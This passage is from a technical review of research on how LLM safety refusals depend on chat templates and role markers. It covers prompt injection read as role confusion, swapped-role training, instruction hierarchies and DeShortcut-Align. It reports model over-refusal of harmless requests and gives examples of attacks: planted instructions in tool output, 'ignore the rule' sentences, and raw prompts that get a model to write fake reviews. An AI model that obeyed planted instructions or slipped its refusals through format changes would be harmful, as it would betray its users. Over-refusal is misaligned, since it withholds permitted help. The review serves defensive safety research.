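According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models also learn from ordinary chat data to give privileged roles more influence, because responses in that data nearly always follow the instructions in those roles. The paper concludes that labelling roles correctly is a security requirement.

Models may not rely on the markers as much as these defences assume. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to detect which role a model internally assigns to text. They used identical web text under each role's markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When they labelled messages that people had written to chatbots as tool output, the classifiers still gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text, depending on the model. The models seemed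 to infer the role mainly from how the text sounded. Planted instructions that the classifiers scored as most like user text succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 2% for those scored as least like it.

If markers have little influence on how models assign roles, training on swapped roles can do less damage. But the influence they do have may be fragile, and some defences rely on it.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show another way training on swapped roles can go wrong. They trained Llama 3 8B to follow the system message and treat the user's message as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned to recognise certain types of task as instructions, whatever role they appeared in.

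Training on swapped examples, in which the model still had to follow whatever was in the system message, raised its resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 96%. But the model learned to treat text near the beginning of the prompt as the instruction. Placing a few general sentences before the real instruction cut its accuracy on a diagnostic test from 100% to below 50%. More varied examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues call the process "iterative patching" and expect new shortcuts to appear. New shortcuts could also appear after training on Shayegani and colleagues' eight layouts.

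Wang and colleagues also propose a more general remedy, which is to leave a gap in the position numbers between system and user text so that every token carries some information about its role. In their tests, this made models depend less on both shortcuts and reduced ordinary ability no more than normal fine-tuning did.

### Can refusal ignore roles while obedience respects them?

In principle, a model can refuse a harmful request wherever it appears and still consider roles when deciding which harmless instructions to follow, because the two goals apply to different situations. Wallace and colleagues similarly train their model to ignore the placement of instructions that agree and to consider it when instructions conflict. Swapped layouts contain only one request, so there is no conflict.

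The desired behaviour can be written out for simple cases:

| | Only request, ordinary layout | Only request, altered layout | Inside a document supplied for another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | refuse | refuse | do the user's task and don't act on the request |
| Harmless request | answer | answer | do the user's task and don't act on the request |

The last column shows why refusal cannot ignore roles completely. A moderator may ask a model to classify a threatening message, or a user may ask for a summary of an article that quotes a harmful request. A model that refused whenever such text appeared could do neither task. Refusal should depend on what the model is asked to do, and the model sometimes needs the roles to work that out.

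Shayegani and colleagues' training data cover only the first two columns. A developer could add examples of the third, in which documents contain harmless planted instructions and the answers ignore them. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes data of this kind. Its training recipe places a planted instruction at a random position within the data but keeps the chat template and the meaning of each role fixed. It trains the model to prefer its own answer to the user's instruction over its own answer to the planted one.

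The harm from training on swapped roles may also be limited. Shayegani and colleagues swapped only the user and assistant markers, while most defences against planted instructions depend on distinguishing user messages from tool output. It is unknown whether the damage would spread from one pair of roles to another.

A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the two goals can interfere with each other in practice. They gave models a system message with a rule, such as not recommending specific investments, and a user request that broke it. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rule, either in the user message or in the system message. A model should disregard this sentence when it comes from the user, but has good reason to obey it in the system message, where the developer sets the rules. Before additional training, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence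 was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After training on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The training was meant to make the model respect roles, but it made refusals almost independent of role in a case where the role should have mattered.

No published experiment appears to test resistance to both jailbreaks and prompt injection under altered role markers. Shayegani and colleagues did not test prompt injection. *SecAlign* (2024), a successor to StruQ, says that its defence does not cover jailbreaks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this work to more levels of authority, but it too addresses conflicts between instructions.

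OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) comes closest to a joint test. It trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions of different rank. The model's score on an internal prompt injection benchmark rose from 0.44 to 1.00. With a safety policy in the system message, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it remained about as helpful. Respect for roles and safe refusals therefore improved together, but the model always received its normal role markers. Its refusals may also have improved because it followed the policy in the system message more closely, and that benefit could disappear if someone removed or mislabelled the message.

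A fairly simple direct test would be to plant harmless instructions in documents and count how often Shayegani and colleagues' three models follow them before and after training. Researchers could also apply Ye and colleagues' classifiers to both versions of each model to see whether the training had weakened its internal distinction between roles.

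## Reasoning models trained with the template hidden

A developer can keep the canonical template and prevent the model from using its tokens during part of the training, instead of writing out altered layouts. Liu and colleagues do this in DeShortcut-Align for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The method narrowed the template gap in all six of their main comparisons, but safety on raw prompts rose clearly in only three, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The evidence for hiding the template is better than those results suggest, because the full method includes a second step that makes models less safe on raw prompts.

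### Shortcut learning

Liu and colleagues treat dependence on the template as a case of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. Every star in the training data was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once position stopped predicting the answer.

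Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule. Refusal data in a single template are similarly ambiguous. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) gives formatting patterns and simple rules about words as examples of shortcuts in language models. Liu and colleagues look for both a format shortcut, which ties refusal to the chat template, and a lexical shortcut, which ties refusal to alarming words such as "exploit", even in harmless requests.

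Networks seem to learn whichever rule is simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features did not reduce the networks' accuracy, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

Unlike a star's position, a chat template is the same around harmful and harmless requests, so a model cannot use it alone to decide when to refuse. A model that refused whenever it saw the template would also refuse mathematics problems, yet the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 benchmark. That model more likely learned to refuse when it saw both the template and some sign of harm, which would fit Leong and colleagues' finding that the template tokens carry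 the model's judgement of the request.

### Three phases of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each request, a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Liu and colleagues mainly used GRPO, a version that compares each response with the others in its group. With four responses per request and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_4$, the advantage of response $i$ is

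$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_4) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

They tracked an ordinary run of this training on safety data and divided it into three phases:

| Steps | What changed | Their interpretation |
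|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | reward rose quickly, over-refusal rose, the template gap widened | the model tied refusal to the template |
| 40–100 | reward stayed near its maximum, the gap narrowed, over-refusal kept rising | the model tied refusal to alarming words |
| After 100 | reward levelled off near 1.0, the policy-gradient loss (the part of the loss that comes from rewards) shrank sharply | too little training signal remained for the model to learn anything better |

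The widening gap in the first phase is direct evidence that refusals were becoming more dependent on format. The second phase is more ambiguous, because the gap has to narrow as a model comes to refuse nearly every harmful request in both formats, whatever the refusals depend on. Rising over-refusal could also mean that the model was becoming more inclined to refuse in general.

For the third phase, Liu and colleagues borrow an idea from *Gradient Starvation* (2020). When a network learns one feature faster than the others, it soon handles most training examples correctly with that feature alone. Those examples then contribute little to further learning, so the network may never learn the other features. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, each example pushes the model towards the correct token with a strength proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already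 gives that token. If a shortcut has raised $p$ from 0.50 to 0.99, the push is 50 times weaker, even if the model has not learned what makes the request harmful.

That paper proves the effect for a simplified network with two classes and cross-entropy loss. Liu and colleagues call their own case only "analogous", and there is a simpler explanation for the fading signal. When all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a reinforcement learning system, describes this as a general problem with GRPO that grows as a model answers more prompts correctly in every response. A model that had learned to judge harm perfectly would lose its training signal in the same way. The third phase therefore explains why a model with a bad rule might stop improving, but it isn't evidence that the rule is bad.

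### A second pass without the template

DeShortcut-Align runs each harmful training example through the model twice, once normally and once with attention to the template tokens blocked, so that no other token can draw information from them. The blocked tokens include the markers that open the assistant's turn and the reasoning. If these tokens normally carry the model's judgement about harm, the model has to form that judgement from the words of the request in the second pass.

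Let $X$ be the request in its template, $X_{\text{hid}}$ the same sequence with the template hidden, and $y$ the safe response, including its reasoning. The loss for supervised fine-tuning is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid X) \; - \; \alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid X_{\text{hid}})$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The second term is what Liu and colleagues call the consistency loss. It does not compare the two outputs directly, unlike the Jensen–Shannon term that Sadrieh and Štefánik tested for reworded requests. It simply trains the same response in both conditions. In effect, this is template augmentation with two formats, the second of which has half the weight of the first.

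The second format differs slightly from a raw prompt because the template tokens keep their places in the sequence. The model also predicts the first word of its response from the vector at the last template token, and that vector starts out as a representation of the token. So the template is not completely hidden, at least for the first word.

In reinforcement learning there is no prewritten $y$. The model writes a response with the template visible, and a judge (GPT-4o) gives it a score $R_{\text{judge}}$ between 0 and 1. Training then makes that response more probable with the template hidden, but only if it passes a safety gate:

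$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = G \cdot \big(-\log p_\theta(y \mid X_{\text{hid}})\big), \qquad G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{judge}} > 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the gate, the model would learn to repeat its own unsafe answers. For a harmful request, the judge gives half a point for safe reasoning and half for a safe answer, so a response passes only if both are safe.

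The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pg}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{dyn}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pg}}$ is the policy-gradient loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model close to its starting point. The weight $\lambda_{\text{dyn}}$ is normally 0.1, but the software reduces it whenever the consistency term would exceed ten times the policy-gradient loss. For example, if $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = 2$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pg}} = 0.01$, the consistency term would be 0.2, which is 20 times the policy-gradient loss, so the software halves the weight to 0.05.

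This cap switches off when the policy-gradient loss falls below 0.001. The consistency term could then be hundreds of times larger than the policy-gradient loss, and training would mostly teach the model to copy its own approved responses with the template hidden. Liu and colleagues report that the policy-gradient loss stayed much stronger under their method than in the ordinary run, so this may have happened rarely.

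The training sets were small. Fine-tuning used 1,000 harmful requests from a safety dataset that Wang, Tu and colleagues describe in *STAR-1*, plus 627 harmless ones. It ran for five epochs, with the consistency loss added from the third epoch on. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used 400 harmful and 220 harmless requests, or 340 and 170 for the largest model. It ran for two epochs, with the consistency loss added in the second.

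### Harmless requests with alarming words

The added harmless requests are a separate step, which targets the lexical shortcut. Liu and colleagues first find the tokens in each harmful request that most affect the model's refusal. They replace one token $x_i$ at a time with a neutral mask and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes. If the refusal has tokens $y_t$ at positions $t \in A$, and $\tilde{X}^{(i)}$ is the input with $x_i$ masked, the token's score is

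$$s(x_i) = \left| \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \Big( \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{X}^{(i)}, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) \Big) \right|$$

The model's reasoning stays fixed, so the score reflects only the final refusal. The score is an average over the raw prompt and two versions of the template, because the score from a single format can be misleading. For example, in one request about insider trading, the opening word "Imagine" scored very high in the raw prompt but not in either version of the template.

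GPT-4o then writes a harmless request containing up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens. For the insider trading request, it used tokens such as "unpublished", "knowledge" and "sophisticated" in a request about presenting economic research at an academic conference. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, writes the helpful answer.

In a test of 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones built from them in this way, a model with ordinary GRPO training resisted 98.7% of the harmful requests but failed to help fully with 94.7% of the harmless ones. After DeShortcut-Align, the figures were 98.0% and 32.7%. Because the same procedure produced the test and the training examples, the improvement may be smaller on other requests. The rates for harmless requests include answers with unnecessary warnings, so the rates of refusal alone would be lower.

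In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) independently found that models built to filter unsafe text also rely too much on keywords, and lose accuracy when the keywords are distributed differently. But alarming words in requests may not be the only cause of over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* attributes a significant part of it to the stock sentence that declines the request in training responses, as distinct from the explanation that follows.

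The careful choice of tokens also accounts for only part of the benefit. Ordinary fine-tuning left the 7B model with an average over-refusal rate of 48.7%. Adding harmless requests built around randomly chosen tokens lowered it to 35.3%, and using the highest-scoring tokens instead lowered it to 28.0%. Safety under the canonical template also fell less with the highest-scoring tokens, by about four points compared with ten for random ones.

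### Safety on raw prompts

Liu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained to imitate R1. They calculated safety scores from Llama Guard's classifications of the models' answers to harmful requests from WildJailbreak, StrongReject and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

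They average these scores over the three benchmarks for the canonical template but not for raw prompts, so the raw-prompt column below averages their separate figures in the same way. Ability is the average score on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each cell shows the result for ordinary training first and DeShortcut-Align second.

| Model and training | Canonical template | Raw prompt | Template gap | Over-refusal | Ability |
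|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuning | 90.2 → 86.1 | 77.4 → 82.5 | 12.83 → 3.57 | 48.7 → 33.7 | 62.1 → 62.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | 99.9 → 97.1 | 93.4 → 93.4 | 6.54 → 3.63 | 74.3 → 31.0 | 63.9 → 65.8 |
| 14B, fine-tuning | 95.4 → 88.6 | 87.8 → 84.7 | 7.55 → 3.97 | 45.0 → 22.7 | 67.5 → 70.3 |
| 14B, GRPO | 99.5 → 95.0 | 87.9 → 91.3 | 11.65 → 3.69 | 42.3 → 20.3 | 73.9 → 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 94.8 → 88.1 | 79.0 → 75.2 | 15.81 → 12.92 | 43.0 → 27.7 | 75.9 → 78.0 |
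| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 99.6 → 98.3 | 86.1 → 92.9 | 13.46 → 5.38 | 34.0 → 18.7 | 77.7 → 78.5 |

The canonical score fell in every row, which accounts for much of the narrowing. It accounts for all of the narrowing in the 7B model with GRPO, because that model's safety on raw prompts did not change. Fine-tuning with DeShortcut-Align made the 14B model and Qwen3-4B less safe in both formats.

The 7B model's gain after fine-tuning, from 77.4 to 82.5, came entirely from StrongReject. Its raw-prompt score on that benchmark rose from 77.7 to 96.5, while its scores on the other two each fell by less than three points. The larger gains under GRPO are more convincing. For instance, Qwen3-4B's score on WildChat rose from 72.2 to 89.5.

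Each of these rows comes from a single training run, and each benchmark has 250 to 370 requests, so differences of three or four points could be partly chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning three times only on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the result was much clearer. Average safety on raw prompts rose from 61.5 to 73.3, with gains on all three benchmarks, while the canonical score barely changed, from 85.3 to 85.2. The three ordinary runs scored between 60.7 and 62.0 on raw prompts and the three new ones between 71.4 and 75.8, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference.

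PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, left the 7B model more dependent on the template than GRPO did. DeShortcut-Align raised the model's safety on raw prompts from 80.8 to 89.0. The published template gap for that run, 5.73 points, is less reliable because it is based on a WildJailbreak score of 94.32%. No whole number of correct results out of 250 can produce that score, and it is identical to the one printed for WildChat.

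A model can also become safer on raw prompts simply by refusing more. In Liu and colleagues' tests, RealSafe-R1, another safety-tuned version of the same 7B model, averaged 87.7 on raw prompts, five points above their own fine-tuned model. But its over-refusal rate was 69%, about twice that of their model.

### The consistency loss by itself

On the 7B model, Liu and colleagues also tested each step without the other. The raw-prompt averages again come from their separate scores.

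| Training | Consistency loss | Added harmless requests | Canonical template | Raw prompt | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | no | no | 90.2 | 77.4 | 48.7 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuning | no | yes | 85.9 | 71.5 | 28.0 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning | yes | no | 91.1 | 86.2 | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes | 86.1 | 82.5 | 33.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | no | no | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
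| GRPO | no | yes | 98.4 | 85.5 | 28.7 | 65.1 |
| GRPO | yes | no | 99.3 | 96.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| GRPO | yes | yes | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |

Without the added harmless requests, the consistency loss raised safety on raw prompts by about nine points in fine-tuning and three in GRPO. In both cases, scores rose on all three benchmarks and the canonical score changed by less than a point. With the harmless requests, the consistency loss raised raw-prompt safety by 11 points in fine-tuning and eight in GRPO. The harmless requests themselves lowered raw-prompt safety, which is why the full method did not change the 7B model's raw-prompt score under GRPO.

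The consistency loss did little to reduce over-refusal, which stayed at 48% after fine-tuning and 70% after GRPO. Making refusals less dependent on format evidently does not help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. The average ability score fell by 1.4 points after fine-tuning and 0.8 points after GRPO. The largest drop was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the fine-tuned model's score fell from 46.5 to 39.6.

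The runs with only the added harmless requests are hard to square with the explanation that Liu and colleagues offer for format shortcuts. In an appendix, they represent the model's output as

$$\hat{Y} = \theta_C^\top C + \theta_S^\top S$$

where $C$ is the meaning of the request, which varies a great deal, and $S$ is a shortcut that is nearly the same in every example. Because $S$ hardly varies, the second term can supply only a constant output. If almost every correct response is a refusal, a constant is good enough, and training stops before the model learns to use $C$. If the correct responses vary, as they do in mathematics, a constant leaves errors, and the model has to learn from the meaning.

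Adding harmless requests with helpful answers widened the template gap from 12.8 to 14.4 points in fine-tuning and from 6.5 to 12.9 in GRPO. By the reasoning above, it should have weakened the format shortcut, since a constant output no longer fits the data. Perhaps the harmless examples made the model more willing to answer alarming requests in general, while the template still supported its refusals of harmful ones. Raw prompts would then lose more refusals than templated ones.

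Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the consistency loss while keeping the added harmless requests. The rows with weight 0 repeat the runs without this loss.

| Training | Weight | Canonical template | Raw prompt | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 85.9 | 71.5 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 |
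| GRPO | 0 | 98.4 | 85.5 | 91.2 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 98.8 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| GRPO | 0.05 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| GRPO | 0.1 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 88.6 |

Safety on raw prompts rises almost steadily with the weight, which is good evidence that the consistency loss causes the improvement. In fine-tuning, even the model trained with the largest weight solved only nine fewer of the 500 mathematics problems than the model trained without the consistency loss. In GRPO, the model with the largest weight solved 13 fewer problems than the one without the consistency loss and 19 fewer than the one with the weight of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues chose. That drop may be real, but the margin of error on a single score is about two and a half percentage points. Liu and colleagues do not report over-refusal for the other weights, so it is unclear whether a higher weight would have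 been better overall.

The second pass also gives the model extra refusal training, and no comparison run gave it the same amount with the template visible. The Vicuna and vision-language experiments had the same weakness. It matters less here, at least in fine-tuning, because general refusal training should have raised the canonical score too. That score rose only from 90.2 to 91.1, although it could have gone higher, while the raw-prompt score rose by nearly nine points.

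### One template and its absence

The paper's appendix shows two pieces of template for the DeepSeek models. One is the basic chat template, with markers for the start of the text, the user and the assistant. The other is a paragraph that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and instructs the assistant to reason before answering, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prints nearly the same paragraph as the template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

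That paragraph also instructs the model to think before answering. If the templated tests included it, the raw prompts lacked that instruction as well as the format, which may explain some of the template gap. DeepSeek's recommended setup doesn't include the paragraph. NVIDIA's model card *deepseek r1 distill qwen 7b* repeats DeepSeek's advice to avoid system prompts and put all instructions in the user's message.

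The safety tests compared the standard templated input with the same input without its template. The raw prompt was technically a held-out format, because the models had trained with the template hidden, not deleted. But hiding the template is meant to imitate deleting it, so this is a mild test of whether the training carries over to new formats. Liu and colleagues did not test a foreign template, damaged markers, swapped roles or a rearranged message. A model that has learned to work without template tokens might still fail when given misleading ones.

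They did test three jailbreaks absent from training. The share of attacks that the 7B model resisted rose from 82.7% to 91.7% with fine-tuning and from 92.7% to 97.7% with reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model doesn't rely on secondary shortcuts. But the attacks rewrite a request or add text to it, so they provide little evidence about shortcuts in the template.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a reasoning model for 20 fake positive reviews of an iPhone repair store and 20 fake negative reviews of a rival. A model trained on the STAR-1 data refuses when the template is present. Without the template, it starts reasoning as though it were the user, considers whether anti-spam policies might catch the reviews, and then helps. The model trained with DeShortcut-Align also starts by continuing the user's message, with a sentence about "my rival's customers", but then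 switches to the assistant's point of view, checks the request against its policies and refuses. So the training did not teach the model where the user's message ends, but the model still refused in this case.

Over-refusal on raw prompts is a larger unknown. In fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues applied the consistency loss only to harmful requests, so refusal was the correct response whenever the template was hidden. The Vicuna experiment may have had the same flaw. The fine-tuned 7B model probably did not learn to refuse every prompt without a template, since it still gave unsafe answers to 23% of WildJailbreak's raw prompts, but it could have learned a weaker tendency to refuse them. In the published pseudocode for reinforcement learning, the consistency loss can also apply to harmless requests, but only if the judge gives the response full marks. A plain helpful answer scores only half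 and is excluded, because full marks require the response to acknowledge why the request might look sensitive. Liu and colleagues report one over-refusal rate per benchmark, with no separate figure for raw prompts.

Attention blocking also does not affect the format tokens that end a model's reasoning, because they belong to the response. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that the internal refusal signal drops sharply at those tokens in several poorly aligned reasoning models.

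Developers can instead write out different layouts and train the model on them. *PrAg-PO* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning for mathematics, using 35 prompt templates for a small DeepSeek model, several of them variants of the same paragraph about a user and an assistant. Attention blocking is simpler because the developer doesn't have to choose layouts or check how each one is tokenized. However, it trains the model for only one altered condition, in which the template has no influence, while written-out layouts can include the wrong or broken markers that a model might receive.

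## Later fine-tuning and distillation under a single template

The Vicuna, vision-language and reasoning experiments all measured refusals right after refusal training. But people who download an open model often train it further on harmless data for their own tasks, usually in one format. This can unintentionally weaken refusals, often most in the format of the new data. Two research groups therefore recommend training in one format and deploying in another. That advice works only if the effects of training depend on format, and template augmentation is meant to reduce that kind of dependence.

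### School mathematics in five layouts

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a separate model in each of five layouts and tested each model in all five. Two layouts had no chat markers. The other three kept Llama 2's instruction markers but differed in the fixed text inside them. The basic version added almost nothing, another added a general description of the task, and the last added Meta's safety prompt, which instructs the model to avoid harmful content.

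For the safety test, they wrote 400 blunt requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, subjects on which fine-tuned models had often given harmful answers. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates in percent for the three chat layouts:

| Layout in training | Tested in basic chat | Tested with task description | Tested with safety prompt |
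|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Question and answer labels, no markers | 7.8 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Basic chat | 11.0 | 20.5 | 1.1 |
| Chat with task description | 8.1 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.8 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

In each column, the model trained in the tested layout has the highest rate. However, changing the layout after training does not always lower the rate. The model trained in basic chat had a rate of 11.0% in that layout, 20.5% with the task description and 34.1% with question and answer labels alone. Switching to the latter two layouts did not help because Llama 2 was already less safe in them before the mathematics training.

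The pattern is weaker in other models. When Lyu and colleagues tested three fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 in basic chat, the one trained in basic chat was the safest, at 22.8%. Mistral 7B's rate in basic chat was 50% before fine-tuning and between 72% and 77% afterwards, whichever layout it was fine-tuned in.

"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning: The Crucial Role of Prompt Templates" mainly recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment. For Llama 2, this gave an attack success rate of 1.1%, compared with 18.1% when the prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, but mathematics accuracy was 30.0% instead of 33.5%. Because a safety prompt also contains instructions to behave well, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

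Training under one template can also fail to improve performance under another. Llama 2 solved 20.3% of the problems in basic chat before training and 33.4% after training in that layout. Training with question and answer labels raised the basic chat score to 31.9%, but training with the task description lowered it to 15.6%.

### Adding refusals to the mathematics

Lyu and colleagues then added 2,483 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, to the mathematics data, using the same layout as the problems. On the 400 blunt requests, the rate fell from 11.0% to 0.3% for training and testing in basic chat, and from 46.4% to 1.3% with the task description. Most of the added requests were short and direct, much like those in the test.

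A harder test used 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to at most 4% of them. Each cell below shows the rate without the added refusals and then with them:

| Layout in training | Tested in basic chat | Tested with task description | Tested with safety prompt |
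|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat | 22 → 14 | 52 → 28 | 5 → 4 |
| Chat with task description | 17 → 12 | 41 → 13 | 1 → 1 |
| Chat with safety prompt | 32 → 10 | 59 → 6 | 38 → 12 |

So the template still mattered on unfamiliar requests. The model trained on refusals in basic chat had a rate of 14% in basic chat and 28% with the task description. But using the same layout in training and testing was no longer reliably the worst choice. When tested with the task description, the model trained with it did better than the one trained in basic chat, perhaps because its refusal examples also used the task description.

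Each result comes from a single run, and all 100 requests end in nearly the same way, so the smaller differences mean little. Lyu and colleagues did not try spreading the added refusals over several layouts, which would have directly tested template augmentation during later training.

### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The student sees the correct answer and also the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Budathoki and colleagues gave the two signals equal weight:

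$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss on the written answer. The second term measures how far the student's probabilities $q_\theta$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$.

The experiments used three teacher-student pairs of chat models: Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B with Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 2.5 3B. The data were 11,435 harmless instructions from Dolly, a public collection with human-written answers. Each student trained with LoRA for eight epochs, in either its canonical template or the plain instruction layout.

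The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured with the canonical template unless a column is labeled otherwise. Answer quality is the average Rouge-L score, on a scale of 0 to 100, across four sets of ordinary instructions.

| Student | Format in training | SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench, plain layout | HarmBench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | no distillation | 26.7 | 35.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
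| Llama | plain | 27.4 | 50.6 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama | canonical | 30.9 | 54.4 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | no distillation | 16.0 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma | plain | 19.2 | 41.0 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| Gemma | canonical | 51.4 | 71.5 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | no distillation | 36.3 | 44.9 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen | plain | 34.9 | 57.7 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen | canonical | 41.0 | 54.1 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

When tested under the canonical template, all three students were less safe after canonical training than after plain training. Gemma's difference on SORRY-Bench is 32 points, far too large to be chance. Llama's is only 3.5 points, which is weak evidence because scores can vary more than that between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on Dolly five times with different random seeds,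 and at one stage its SORRY-Bench score ranged from 73% to 82%.

The students also learned less from plain training. Gemma's answer quality rose by 1.3 points, compared with 7.8 after canonical training. Budathoki and colleagues deny that the plain-trained students are safer merely because they follow instructions less well. They point out that the plain-trained Llama scored lower on quality than a Llama fine-tuned in the canonical template without a teacher, yet gave more harmful answers on HarmBench. This argument relies on the 29.8% in the table, which is probably unrepresentative. For Gemma and Qwen, the simpler reading is that plain training barely changed how the students behave in the canonical template.

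The gain in quality may be partly a change of style, because Rouge-L measures overlap with reference answers. On one of the four instruction sets, canonical training slightly lowered every student's score. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that training Llama 2 on Alpaca, another harmless dataset, cut its win rate from 83% to 26% in AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers.

### Changes in the refusal direction

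Budathoki and colleagues also measured how much distillation changed each student's refusal direction. After plain training, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.99 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. After canonical training, it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. In Gemma, the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the direction also fell by half.

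This matches the models' behaviour, but the measurement is biased towards plain training. Budathoki and colleagues calculated the direction using harmless requests from Dolly, which was also the training data, and measured everything in the canonical template. Canonical training would therefore move the vectors for those requests even if it did not change the model's judgement of harm.

A small experiment on 40 harmful requests gives some causal evidence. Adding the original refusal direction to the plain-trained students cut their attack success rates from 7.5–15% to 0–5%. Removing the direction from the canonically trained Gemma raised its rate from 25% to 62.5%, so that model still relied on the direction for many of its refusals. The same removal lowered Llama's rate, but only because it made nearly a quarter of the answers repetitive or off topic.

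### Separate templates for teacher and student

A teacher and its student can read the same instruction in different formats. Budathoki and colleagues tried every combination for Llama and Gemma, and tested the students in the canonical template:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 27.4 | 29.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
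| plain | canonical | 26.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| canonical | plain | 28.3 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
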